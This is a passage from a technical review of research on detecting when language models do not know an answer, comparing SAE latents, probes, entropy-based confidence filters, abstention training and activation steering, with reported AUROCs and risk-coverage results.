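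Another possibility is that the latents only measure how predictable the text is. After "12 Angry", a model can easily predict "Men", whereas an unfamiliar name is hard to predict. Ferrando and colleagues compared the latents' activity with the probability of each token in ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.067, which they call negligible. But a latent that is active on fewer than 1% of tokens can't correlate strongly with anything measured over all of them. If we treat the known-entity latent of Gemma 2 2B as either on or off, its correlation of 0.067 means that the tokens that activate it are nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. The correlation for the unknown-entity latent is zero, so predictability is a more plausible explanation for the known-entity latent.

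### From familiar entities to answerable questions

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar entities would miss many questions the model cannot answer, such as the one about Kalai's birthday. A film counts as known if the model gets two of its attributes right, such as the director and the genre. The model may still be unable to give the film's running time, and a latent that detects familiar titles would not flag that question.

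Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for a latent that responds to the whole question. They used a small chat model, Gemma 2B IT, and kept only the questions it had answered, since no warning is needed when the model abstains. They left out questions about players because the model declined nearly all of them. They looked for latents whose average strength at the last token before the answer differed most between questions the model then answered correctly and questions it got wrong. The best one had an AUROC of 0.732, which corresponds to catching about a third of the errors while flagging 10% of the correct answers.

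In ordinary text, this latent is active in sentences about things nobody has disclosed or found out, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It may therefore represent missing information in general, and so also activate weakly when the model itself lacks the information.

### Why invented names are easier to detect

Results for invented entities look far better. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matching questions about real things. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out questions. A single SAE latent was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, which amounts to an AUROC of 0.94. In the same model, Ferrando and colleagues' latent had an AUROC of only 0.745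 for real entities that the model knows nothing about.

With a sample this small, a detector that raises no false alarm on 50 real questions could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 6%. The more important difference is that the detector may only have to notice an odd name. "Norlandia" isn't in the list of countries, so a model can recognise it as odd without checking whether it remembers any particular fact.

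Some of the signal is available before the model does any processing. A language model first looks up a fixed vector, called an embedding, for each token. Galeone and colleagues found that these vectors are shorter for the invented names, and that their length alone sorted 83% of the questions correctly. A token's embedding doesn't depend on the rest of the question, so this signal can't come from what the model recalls about the subject. It probably reflects how common the pieces of the name are.

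The chat model was also worse at detecting invented things when their names sounded plausible. In another test, it declined 40% of questions about invented places like Karvistan, but only 13% of questions about things like the Treaty of Valmora, which only someone who knows history would recognise as false. These percentages are abstention rates, whereas the perfect AUROC was measured on the obviously invented names.

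Galeone and colleagues address the worry about superficial cues by testing real entities. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, separated obscure entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993. They take this to mean that the model tracks how well it knows an entity, but it could equally be tracking how often a name occurs in text. The two can differ, since a model may know that Nauru's government sits in Yaren even though Nauru is an obscure country.

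### Name form and popularity

The form of a name affects the known-entity latent even when the entity stays the same. Che and Li asked the same question twice about 500 entities, once with a common name and once with a rare one, for example "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". The common name raised the latent's activity. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the common name also raised the share of correct answers by 11 percentage points. A model may well have learned facts under one name that it can't recall when given another.

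Popularity is harder to separate from knowledge, because models learn more about things people write about often. In Cheang and colleagues' data, the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page identified errors with no basis in recall about as well as the known-entity latent identifies known entities, and counting visits requires no access to the model. Visit counts did not help identify errors based on a strong but wrong association, so a detector that responds mainly to popularity would miss those too.

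An experiment by Sadeghi and Becker gives another reason to suspect that much of the signal is not specific to one model. They trained a probe on each of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B to detect PopQA questions that the model could not answer. They then transferred each probe to the other two models, using a linear map between the models' activations fitted on neutral text. The transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.93, compared with 0.92 to 0.95 for probes trained on the model itself.

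The three models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer. If each probe had mainly learned its own model's gaps, it should have done much worse on the other models. A probe used on a model it wasn't trained on must therefore rely mostly on something the models share, such as the popularity of the subject or a tendency to abstain on the same questions.

A cleaner test would compare known and unknown questions about equally popular subjects, ideally different questions about the same person. A probe that relied on the subject's popularity or name would then fall to about 0.5.

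### Probes against the entropy of the first token

A probe is worth training only if it beats signals the model already provides. One such signal is the entropy of the probabilities the model assigns to every possible first token of its answer. This entropy is near zero if one token is almost certain and high if many are plausible. It comes from the same run of the model as the activation the probe reads, and it requires no training.

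Sadeghi and Becker compared the two on 4,000 PopQA questions. They called a question answerable if at least one of the model's six answers was correct. The probe's AUROC for finding unanswerable questions was higher than the entropy's by 0.15 in LLaMA and 0.11 in Gemma. In Qwen the two were equal, at about 0.88. (For Qwen's probe alone, they report 0.945 elsewhere.)

Those figures are weaker evidence about errors than they seem, because the prompt allowed "I don't know" and the models used it often. LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma abstained on 82%, 92% and 68% of the unanswerable questions, so the probes mostly learned to predict abstention. Entropy is a poor predictor of abstention because it is near zero both when a model is certain to begin with "I" and when it is certain of a correct answer. A fairer baseline for the probe would be the model's probability of starting with "I don't know".

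Among wrong answers alone, the probe still did better than entropy in LLaMA and Gemma at finding errors where the model could reach the correct answer. Its AUROC was 0.13 higher in LLaMA and 0.17 higher in Gemma, but it had no advantage in Qwen. The probes' AUROCs were only 0.61 to 0.64, partly because such errors are rare and five samples don't find all of them.

Entropy distinguished uncertain errors from confident ones better than the probe did, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 compared with 0.59 to 0.71. The difference was statistically significant in LLaMA and Gemma, and adding the probe to the entropy didn't help in any model. A second comparison sets each method's threshold to flag about 10% of correct answers, then measures how much more often the method flags uncertain errors than confident ones.

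| Uncertain errors flagged minus confident errors flagged | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 28 points | 32 points | 21 points |
| First-token entropy | 56 points | 39 points | 47 points |

Entropy has an advantage in distinguishing uncertain errors from confident ones, since the labels depend on how often the model repeats an answer, and a model with several plausible first tokens will repeat itself less. The entropy threshold flagged 63–88% of uncertain errors but only 22–41% of confident ones. A probe that flagged both kinds equally often and at a high rate would be more useful for catching errors, but these probes also flag confident errors less often than uncertain ones.

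### A test without abstentions

Roy and colleagues graded every answer as right or wrong, so their probes could not score higher by predicting abstentions. They tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. Their baseline was the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its finished answer. For each model, they reported the probe's best result across all layers and five token positions, from the end of the question to the fourth token of the answer.

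| AUROC for detecting wrong answers | Best probe | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The probe did worse in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, even though choosing its best layer and position afterwards gave it an advantage. Its AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B was 0.63 at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. At a 10% false alarm rate, the probe would catch about one error in five.

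These probes may be weaker than they could be. Each was trained on about 400 questions, compared with 2,000 for Sadeghi and Becker's. Six of the seven models also had no training as assistants, so they never learned to say that they don't know something. This might affect how clearly their activations show when they don't know an answer.

Roy and colleagues argue that probes are still useful because, unlike methods based on the output, they can flag a question before the model writes any of its answer. Their own baseline does need the whole answer, but another output-based measure, the entropy of the first token, is available as early as the probe's score.

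## Withholding answers with a separate confidence check

A signal that a model doesn't know the answer can be useful even if it never changes what the model writes. In selective answering, the model answers every question as usual, each answer gets a separate confidence score, and the system replaces any answer that scores below a threshold with "I don't know".

Setting the threshold requires questions with known answers that were not used to build the score. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) choose a target risk, such as 10%, and use the loosest threshold that keeps the risk on those questions at or below that target. The risk on new questions will be near the target only if they resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

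### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest score is the probability that the model gave to its own answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities of the answer's $m$ tokens:

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i .$$

An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 scores −0.40. The score also drops when only the wording is in doubt. A model that could equally well write "NYC" or "New York City" gives each a lower probability, even if it never names another city.

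The model can also estimate the probability that its own answer is correct, usually called P(True). A second prompt contains the question, the model's answer, and an instruction to label the answer "True" or "False". The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues sample ten more answers and put two in the same group only if each implies the other, so "NYC" and "New York City" count as one answer. They then apply the entropy formula from R-Tuning's sampling rule to the groups. If six answers name one city, three name another and one names a third, the entropy is 0.90. They use the samples only to compute the score, and the user still sees the original answer.

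The last score comes from a probe that Zhang, Wang and colleagues apply to the activation at the final token of the finished answer, so it can use the answer as well as the question. Fitting the probe takes thousands of graded answers from the same model, and the researchers refit it whenever training changes the model.

### What each score costs

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how long these kinds of scores take to compute on Llama-3.2-3B. The times are averages over four datasets and exclude the time spent generating the original answers.

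| | Seconds per 100 questions | Extra tokens written per question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 4.5 | 0 |
| Probe | 4.6 | 0 |
| Model's own estimate | 174 | 68 |
| Semantic entropy (five samples) | 444 | 224 |

Getting the model's own estimate takes a lot of compute here because the model wrote a reply about its answer. Reading the probabilities of "True" and "False" instead takes only one more pass through the model. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that probes took 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate the answer.

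For semantic entropy, grouping the answers can take longer than sampling them. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) timed a detector that samples four extra answers and has another model group them by meaning. The grouping took 82–88% of the total time for models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and 23–30% for a 70-billion-parameter model, which generates answers more slowly.

The scores also require different levels of access to the model. A company that uses a model through someone else's interface can sample extra answers, but it may not receive token probabilities, and it normally can't read activations.

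### How well the scores find errors

Studies disagree about which score is best. These are Li and colleagues' AUROCs, averaged over eight question-answering datasets.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Model's own estimate | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Probe (SAPLMA) | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy comes last for both models. But on TriviaQA, Phillips and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat a probe for Llama-3.2-3B (0.88 against 0.81) and Ministral-8B (0.82 against 0.75), tied with it for Gemma-3-4B, and did worse for Qwen3-4B (0.84 against 0.89). Their probe was at a disadvantage because it read only the question. The confidence score that works best for one model may not work best for another.

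Semantic entropy can't flag confident errors, because it is zero whenever all the samples agree. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), nearly half of such unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy and probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models often repeat with confidence. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58, while probes had 0.77 to 0.92.

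These ties limit how much a stricter threshold can lower the risk. If 400 of 1,000 answers have zero entropy and 80 of those are wrong, no threshold on entropy can bring the risk below 20%. Phillips and colleagues found such a floor for Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, where scores based on entropy or answer probability could not bring the risk down to 15% without withholding nearly every answer. Adding a probe lowered the floor because the probe gives different scores to answers with the same entropy. Adding the probe also helped in most of their other tests, but not reliably when they combined it with semantic entropy on the hardest medical questions.

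### Abstention training against a filter

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether models trained to abstain are better at choosing which questions to decline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's ternary reward on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, without giving them documents. For comparison, they filtered the untrained models' answers to match TruthRL's coverage for each of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

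| | Share of withheld answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Answer probability | 59.5% |
| Model's own estimate | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy makes an untrained model's errors as easy to identify as those of a model trained with reinforcement learning to abstain. TruthRL, the trained model, still had a lower mean risk than the untrained model with a semantic entropy filter (26.9% against 31.3%) because it gave better answers. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, for example, both methods answered 72.7% of the questions, but the risk was 16.2% for TruthRL and 22.1% for the filter. The filter's abstentions were slightly more accurate (86.8% against 86.2%), so the whole gap came from answers that training had corrected.

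Answer probability did surprisingly badly. The same results imply that withholding answers at random would have given about 55%. The poor result may be because the prompts had the models reason before answering, while the score covered only the final answer. Once a model has concluded in its reasoning that the answer is Paris, for example, it will write "Paris" with near certainty, even if that is wrong.

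### Train for accuracy, then filter

If abstention training does better because it improves the answers, ordinary training for accuracy might also improve the answers that a filter selects from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this combination of training and filtering TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They train the model with the binary reward, then score its answers and withhold the doubtful ones. This reward stops the model from abstaining, but that doesn't matter because the filter decides when to abstain.

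The experiments compared TAPS with TruthRL at three abstention rewards, with UCPO, and with the version of R-Tuning that adds "I am unsure" to an answer. All the methods started from the same models and used the same training questions. The table gives the mean risk when each filter answers as many questions as the trained method does.

| Mean risk at the coverage of | R-Tuning | TruthRL | UCPO |
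|---|---|---|---|
| The trained method itself | 29.0% | 27.4% | 32.0% |
| Untrained model, semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Untrained model, probe | 24.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |
| TAPS, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.3% | 25.5% |
| TAPS, probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO do worse than even a filter on the untrained model. TAPS with a probe has a mean risk 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. It is only 1.5 points better than TruthRL before rounding, and it does better in 17 of the 27 comparisons.

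Nine of those 17 wins are on Qwen3-8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where TAPS wins every comparison and its mean risk is 5 points lower. On the other two models, it wins 8 comparisons and loses 10, and its mean risk is 0.3 points higher. TruthRL wins all three comparisons on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent, because they reuse nine TAPS models at three coverages that are often close together. If we average over the three rewards, TAPS wins in five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The results therefore suggest that TAPS is as good as TruthRL overall and better on Qwen3-8B.

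Accuracy training can also damage the scores that a filter relies on. The training raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 2.4 to 5.9 points, and lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons with a filter on the untrained model. But semantic entropy, P(True) and answer probability often became worse at ranking Llama's answers. Risk rose most for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions at 15% coverage, from 20% to 37% with semantic entropy. The trained model may repeat itself more, which would leave more wrong answers tied at zero entropy. With a probe fitted to the trained model, risk fell from 28% to 24%.

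Zhang, Wang and colleagues also put a probe on top of TruthRL for Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, this combination performed about as well as TAPS. On the other two datasets, it was sometimes better when few questions were answered, while TAPS was better near TruthRL's own coverage. The combination can only lower TruthRL's coverage, because there is no answer to release when TruthRL declines a question.

### When the user sets the threshold

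A calibrated filter can also follow a requested level of confidence, which prompted and trained models often fail to do. Terven and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-14B. They used 500 graded answers to convert each P(True) score into a probability of being correct, and released an answer only if that probability was above the requested threshold. They also trained a selector, a copy of the model with a small add-on to its weights, to judge 8,000 answers that the original model gave to 2,000 training questions. They used four variants of reinforcement learning to teach the model to abstain by itself.

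These TriviaQA results are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The score uses Terven and colleagues' version of the penalty rule, under which a model that declines every question scores 0.

| | Coverage | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
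| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the selector's coverage from about 41% to 21%. The best reinforcement learning variant's coverage fell by only two points. The P(True) filter's coverage fell almost to zero. At 0.85 it released just 2 of 2,000 answers, because its calibrated probabilities almost never went that high. At 0.65 it answered nearly the same share of questions as the selector, so their risks are directly comparable. The filter's risk was 23.0% and the selector's was 16.2%.

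This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than against P(True), because the selector trained on 2,000 questions and each reinforcement learning run on 504, and the reinforcement learning results varied widely between random seeds. However, the selector also took less time to train, with three selectors taking 1.9 hours and twelve reinforcement learning runs taking 23.7.

Neither approach carried over to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. The selector, still calibrated on TriviaQA, answered 9.5% of the questions with a risk of 43% and scored −0.012, which is worse than declining every question. At a threshold of 0.85, at most 15% of its released answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. Strict answer matching caused part of the poor result. After Terven and colleagues corrected a sample of the grades by hand, the score rose to −0.004. All the reinforcement learning variants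 scored lower than the selector on NQ-Open as well.

### Training on the model's own doubt

A confidence score can also replace the answer key when a developer fine-tunes a model to abstain. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) computed the answer probability for each training question before fine-tuning. They made "I'm not sure" the target for the questions with the lowest probabilities and kept the model's own answer for the rest. For comparison, they trained the same models in the style of R-Tuning, with abstention as the target for the questions the model had got wrong.

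Asaria and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 700 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, at roughly matched coverage. The label-free version had a slightly lower risk in five models and a slightly higher risk in Llama-3.1-8B (16.4% against 14.9%). All the confidence intervals overlapped. The test could have missed a real difference, since coverage was as low as 8%, or about 56 answered questions. They also say the small mismatches in coverage would favour their own method.

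Answer probability was a fairly good signal here, with AUROCs from 0.73 to 0.86. The models gave short answers without reasoning first, which fits the explanation of why answer probability failed in the TAPS experiments.

Fine-tuning does not teach the models to recognize confident errors, because a wrong answer given with high probability becomes a training target. Asaria and colleagues report that the signal failed to flag wrong answers on 36% of all questions. That figure must come from a much looser threshold than the matched comparison, where wrong answers made up less than 8% of all questions. The researchers report no comparison between the fine-tuned models and a run-time check that withholds answers using the same score, so it is unclear what training the signal into the weights adds beyond removing the need for a separate check.

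### What a steering method has to beat

A steering direction for abstention usually comes from questions labelled known and unknown. The same labels can train a probe, which a system can use to withhold answers without steering. Gated steering already includes a probe, so the system could simply return "I don't know" whenever the probe flags a question. Withholding answers this way only requires detecting errors, while steering must also change the model's behaviour. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that perfectly detected invented entities barely changed the model's behaviour.

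A steering method should therefore have lower risk than a filter built from the same labels, at the same coverage. Researchers can compare the two at several coverage levels by varying the steering strength. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from high to low confidence, coverage fell from 93% to 33.5%, but risk fell only from 46.3% to 40.8%. If the answers otherwise stayed the same, about 49% of the newly declined questions would have received wrong answers, compared with 46% if the model had declined at random. By the normal approximation from the discussion of probes, a filter with an AUROC of 0.75 would have cut the risk to about 23% at the same coverage. Kumaran and colleagues were testing whether confidence causes abstention, and the large change in coverage was enough for that.

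In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) compared steering with six confidence filters. They steered SAE latents associated with abstaining and answering, mainly in LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about images. The first and last rows below give the harmonic mean of accuracy on answerable questions and abstention on unanswerable ones. The other rows give the share of question pairs in which the model answered the solvable version correctly and declined the unsolvable one.

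| | Steering | Best filter |
|---|---|---|
| Images that don't support an answer (UNK-VQA) | 38.7 | 37.3 |
| Question doesn't fit the image | 57.6 | 54.9 |
| Answer options don't fit the question | 45.5 | 49.4 |
| Correct option missing | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| Flawed mathematics problems (Qwen3.5-2B) | 77.6 | 76.1 |

Steering does slightly better in three comparisons and worse by larger margins in two. Hasanov and colleagues report only one setting per method and did not match coverage, so a gain of one or two points may only reflect a different balance between answering and declining. The questions are also unanswerable from the supplied material, which is a different problem from the model never having learned a fact.

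Better answers don't justify a steering method that is poor at selecting which questions to answer, because a developer can improve answers through accuracy training and still add a filter. The case for steering would be stronger if it caught confident errors that the filters miss. Steering could also be worth using for long replies, even at the same risk as a filter, because withholding a whole reply over one doubtful sentence would discard much that is correct.

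## Steering the model toward abstention

Whereas a confidence filter judges a finished answer, steering gets the model to write the abstention itself. In its simplest form it adds a direction $v$ of length 1, multiplied by a strength $a$, to the activation:

$$h' = h + a\,v .$$

The researcher has to choose the direction, the layer, the tokens and the strength, and each choice can change the result.

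### Direction, layer, tokens and strength

The steering direction can be a mean difference, a probe's weights or the direction of an SAE latent. Ferrando and colleagues steer with one latent at a time. Hasanov and colleagues add three latents associated with abstaining and subtract three associated with answering.

Steering tends to work best in the middle layers. Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B one layer at a time. Steering the middle layers changed abstention the most, while steering the early layers often garbled the text.

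Studies differ most in which tokens they steer. Ferrando and colleagues steer the last token of the entity's name and the tokens that close the user's instruction. Hasanov and colleagues steer every token in the prompt but none in the reply. Sadeghi and Becker steer from the last token of the prompt through the reply. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, steer tokens as the model generates them.

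The same strength can be huge in one model and negligible in another. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker use, an activation has a length of about 10 in LLaMA-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore scale the push to the activation:

$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\, v .$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to the activation, setting $a = 0.1$ turns the activation by about 6 degrees. Ferrando and colleagues add a vector about twice as long as the activation, which would turn it by 63 degrees.

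Strong pushes damage more than the target behaviour. Itai and colleagues found that a strength of 16 changed abstention a lot in Qwen3-4B with little damage to the text, whereas at 32 more than 10% of the replies collapsed, for example by repeating the same tokens. Two directions at equal strength may also disturb the model to different degrees, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at an equal side effect. They measure it on a set $N$ of 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia as the average change in the probabilities of the next token,

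$$K = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{steered}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

and adjust the strength of each direction until $K$ reaches the same small value. This prevents a direction from winning just because it disrupts the model more, at least on neutral text. On the questions themselves, the disruption could still differ.

### Why the best detector may steer poorly

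Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first averages 1 higher on unknown questions than on known ones, and the second has the same average on both kinds of question. The two numbers share the same noise term, which has a standard deviation of 2 and might reflect something irrelevant, such as question length.

The mean-difference direction is $(1, 0)$. It detects unknown questions with an AUROC of only 0.64, because the noise hides most of the difference. The direction $(1, -1)$ subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and separates the two classes perfectly.

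Suppose the later layers use only the first number to determine whether the model abstains. A push of length 1 along the mean difference raises that number by 1. A push of the same length along the perfect detector raises it by only 0.71 and also lowers the second number by 0.71, which may change something unrelated. The second number helps with detection because it measures the noise, but changing it doesn't affect abstention.

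The later layers might instead subtract the two numbers themselves. In that case the detector's direction steers better, because it changes the difference between the numbers by 1.41, while the mean-difference direction changes it by only 1. The activations look the same in both cases, so researchers have to steer the model to find out which case holds.

When Sadeghi and Becker did this for true and false answers, the direction that best detected truth shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did when their side effects were equal. The gap was smaller for "unknown". On uncertain errors, the probe's direction raised abstention by 32 points in LLaMA, compared with 44 for the mean difference, but the two were nearly equal in Qwen (28 and 30) and equal in Gemma (both 18). The gap may have been smaller because the probe they selected for "unknown"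 was already closer to the mean difference.

### Steering with entity latents

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents for known and unknown entities in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but they steered the chat version, which had learned to decline some questions. They asked the model 100 test questions about players, films, cities and songs it knew nothing about, and counted the replies containing set phrases such as "I don't have access to real-time information".

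Without steering, the model declined some questions. Adding the unknown-entity latent raised abstention to almost 100% for all four entity types, and adding the known-entity latent lowered it slightly. The unsteered model declined a question about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but with the known-entity latent added, it made up an answer.

The researchers also removed the unknown-entity direction from the model for good. If $d$ is the direction as a row vector of length 1, they replaced each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with

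$$W' = W - W d^{\top} d ,$$

so that no component could write anything along $d$. The edited model declined far fewer questions. Together with the steering results, this is good evidence that the direction can influence abstention in this model. Steering had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The near-perfect abstention rate is limited evidence that steering is a good way to prevent errors. Every question in the sample was about an unknown entity, so the test couldn't detect whether steering also makes the model decline questions it can answer. The same steering made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player.

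Steering may cause abstention partly by blocking recall. When a model answers a question about an entity, some attention heads gather the parts of the name into the name's last token, and later heads move facts about the entity from there to the end of the prompt. These later heads attend more strongly to known names. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced this attention even for entities the model knew.

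The latents also affect what the model reports about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" an entity, the model favoured "Yes" even for entities it didn't know. Steering with the unknown-entity latent moved it toward "No", and steering with the known-entity latent moved it slightly toward "Yes". All these tests used interventions that the researchers chose, so they don't show whether the model relies on the latents without them. Che and Li later examined that question.

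### Directions from matched questions

If the unknown questions come from one dataset and the known ones from another, part of the mean difference will reflect style and topic, and steering with that part will be useless or harmful.

Itai and colleagues avoid this by pairing each question about a real entity with a matching one about a fictional entity. They computed the direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others. They also computed a second direction from questions about real and fictional entities that came from separate datasets. At the same strength, the direction from matched pairs had a larger effect than the second direction, and random directions had no clear effect.

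Adding the matched direction in the middle layers made Qwen3-4B abstain more often both on questions about fictional entities and on the matching questions about real ones. The direction therefore made the model less likely to answer in general, rather than only strengthening a distinction it already made. The test can't show whether the extra abstentions on fictional entities were worth the lost answers about real ones, because the judge model recorded only whether each reply was an abstention, not whether the remaining answers were correct. The test was also limited because its questions were built in the same way as those used to find the direction, and all its unknown entities were invented.

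Steering affected the model's written reasoning as well as its final reply. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, Qwen3-4B confidently answered 1940. After the researchers added the direction for ambiguous questions, it noted in its reasoning that there had been several pieces of legislation, then asked the user which one they meant.

### Overlap with safety refusal

Steering a model toward "I don't know" might also make it refuse harmless requests on safety grounds. The risk depends partly on how far the abstention direction overlaps with the safety-refusal direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

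Itai and colleagues computed separate directions for fictional entities, ambiguous questions and harmful requests. The cosine was 0.19 between fictional entities and harmful requests, 0.16 between fictional entities and ambiguity, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harmful requests. These values are small, but larger than the cosine with a random direction, which was usually within about 0.02 of zero. With a cosine of 0.19, a push of 16 along one direction also moves the activation by about 3 along the other, and strengths as low as 2 to 4 had noticeable effects. Consistent with this overlap, steering with the direction for fictional entities or for harmful requests also changed how the model handled the other two kinds of question.

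Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found a much larger overlap. They wrote 213 sets of four requests on the same topic. In a set about phone numbers, for example, one request concerns someone who doesn't exist, another concerns a real person's private number, and each has a similarly worded control that the model should answer. They tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, plus a version of each that they fine-tuned on both kinds of refusal. In all six models, the cosine similarity between the knowledge and safety directions was between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most.

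The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Son and colleagues kept a set only if all six models declined the two requests they should have declined and answered both controls. Each of their directions therefore includes the difference between a model about to decline and one about to answer, which is similar whatever the reason for declining. Itai and colleagues kept pairs without checking how the model responded, so their directions depend more on the content of the questions. They also took the requests for their two directions from different sources, whereas Son and colleagues matched the topics.

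Son and colleagues trained probes to separate safety refusals from their controls, and these probes also separated knowledge refusals from their own controls with 80–86% accuracy. But probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50%. A probe trained on missing knowledge evidently relies on features that are less useful for recognising harmful requests.

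Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the answerable control questions. The effect was large in the fine-tuned Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a shared part and a specific part. In the replies they show, the knowledge-specific part led the model to cite missing information, and the safety-specific part led it to give safety reasons. Anyone who steers a model toward abstention should therefore test it on a wide range of harmless requests and read the reasons it gives for refusing.

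The cosine between two directions is not enough to tell how much they interfere. Sadeghi and Becker mapped Qwen's "unknown" direction into Gemma. The mapped direction pointed partly opposite to Gemma's own, with a cosine of −0.36, but it still raised abstention on Gemma's uncertain errors by 7 points. A random direction with the same side effect raised it by 1 point.

### Which errors become abstentions

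Sadeghi and Becker used 4,000 PopQA questions to test whether steering catches the confident errors that filters tend to miss. Their steering direction is the model's average activation on questions where none of its six answers was correct, minus its average on questions where at least one was. They computed the direction on half of the questions and steered the model on the other half, then swapped the halves. The table shows by how many percentage points steering raised abstention when every direction had the same small side effect.

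| | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Confident errors | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers | +7 | +3 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | +7 | +9 | +1 |

In LLaMA, steering made the model decline about 80 of 180 uncertain errors and 13 of 259 confident ones, but it also lost 63 correct answers. It therefore avoided about 1.5 errors for each correct answer lost, compared with about 0.5 if the model had declined the same questions at random. The ratio was 2.9 in Qwen, compared with 0.4 at random, and about 14 in Gemma, compared with 1.4. Gemma's ratio is very uncertain because the model lost only five correct answers. Steering along this direction clearly made the models more likely to decline questions they would have answered wrongly than ones they would have answered correctly.

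Nearly all of that benefit comes from uncertain errors. In LLaMA, confident errors make up about 70% of the errors that remain in these two classes after steering, compared with 59% before. Steering also made LLaMA decline a slightly larger share of its correct answers than of its confident errors.

How easily steering can change an answer seems to explain much of this pattern. An answer that changes when the model is sampled again has close competitors, so a small change in the activations can produce a different reply. Even the random direction affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, and the gap became large at higher strengths. The "unknown" direction produced far more abstentions at the same level of side effects, but it too worked mainly on answers that were already unstable.

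How the direction was built may also matter. Like the probe, it mostly reflects questions the model would decline anyway, so confident errors contributed little to it. A direction computed from wrong answers alone might catch more of these errors, but Sadeghi and Becker did not try one.

Steering rarely replaced an error with the correct answer. Among errors where the model could reach the correct answer when sampled again, steering corrected 11% in LLaMA and 3% in both Qwen and Gemma. The random direction corrected similar shares (6%, 6% and 9%, respectively). Each group has only 33 to 71 questions, so the differences mean little. The corrections seem to come from questions where the model was almost equally likely to give the correct answer, so a change in any direction could have produced it.

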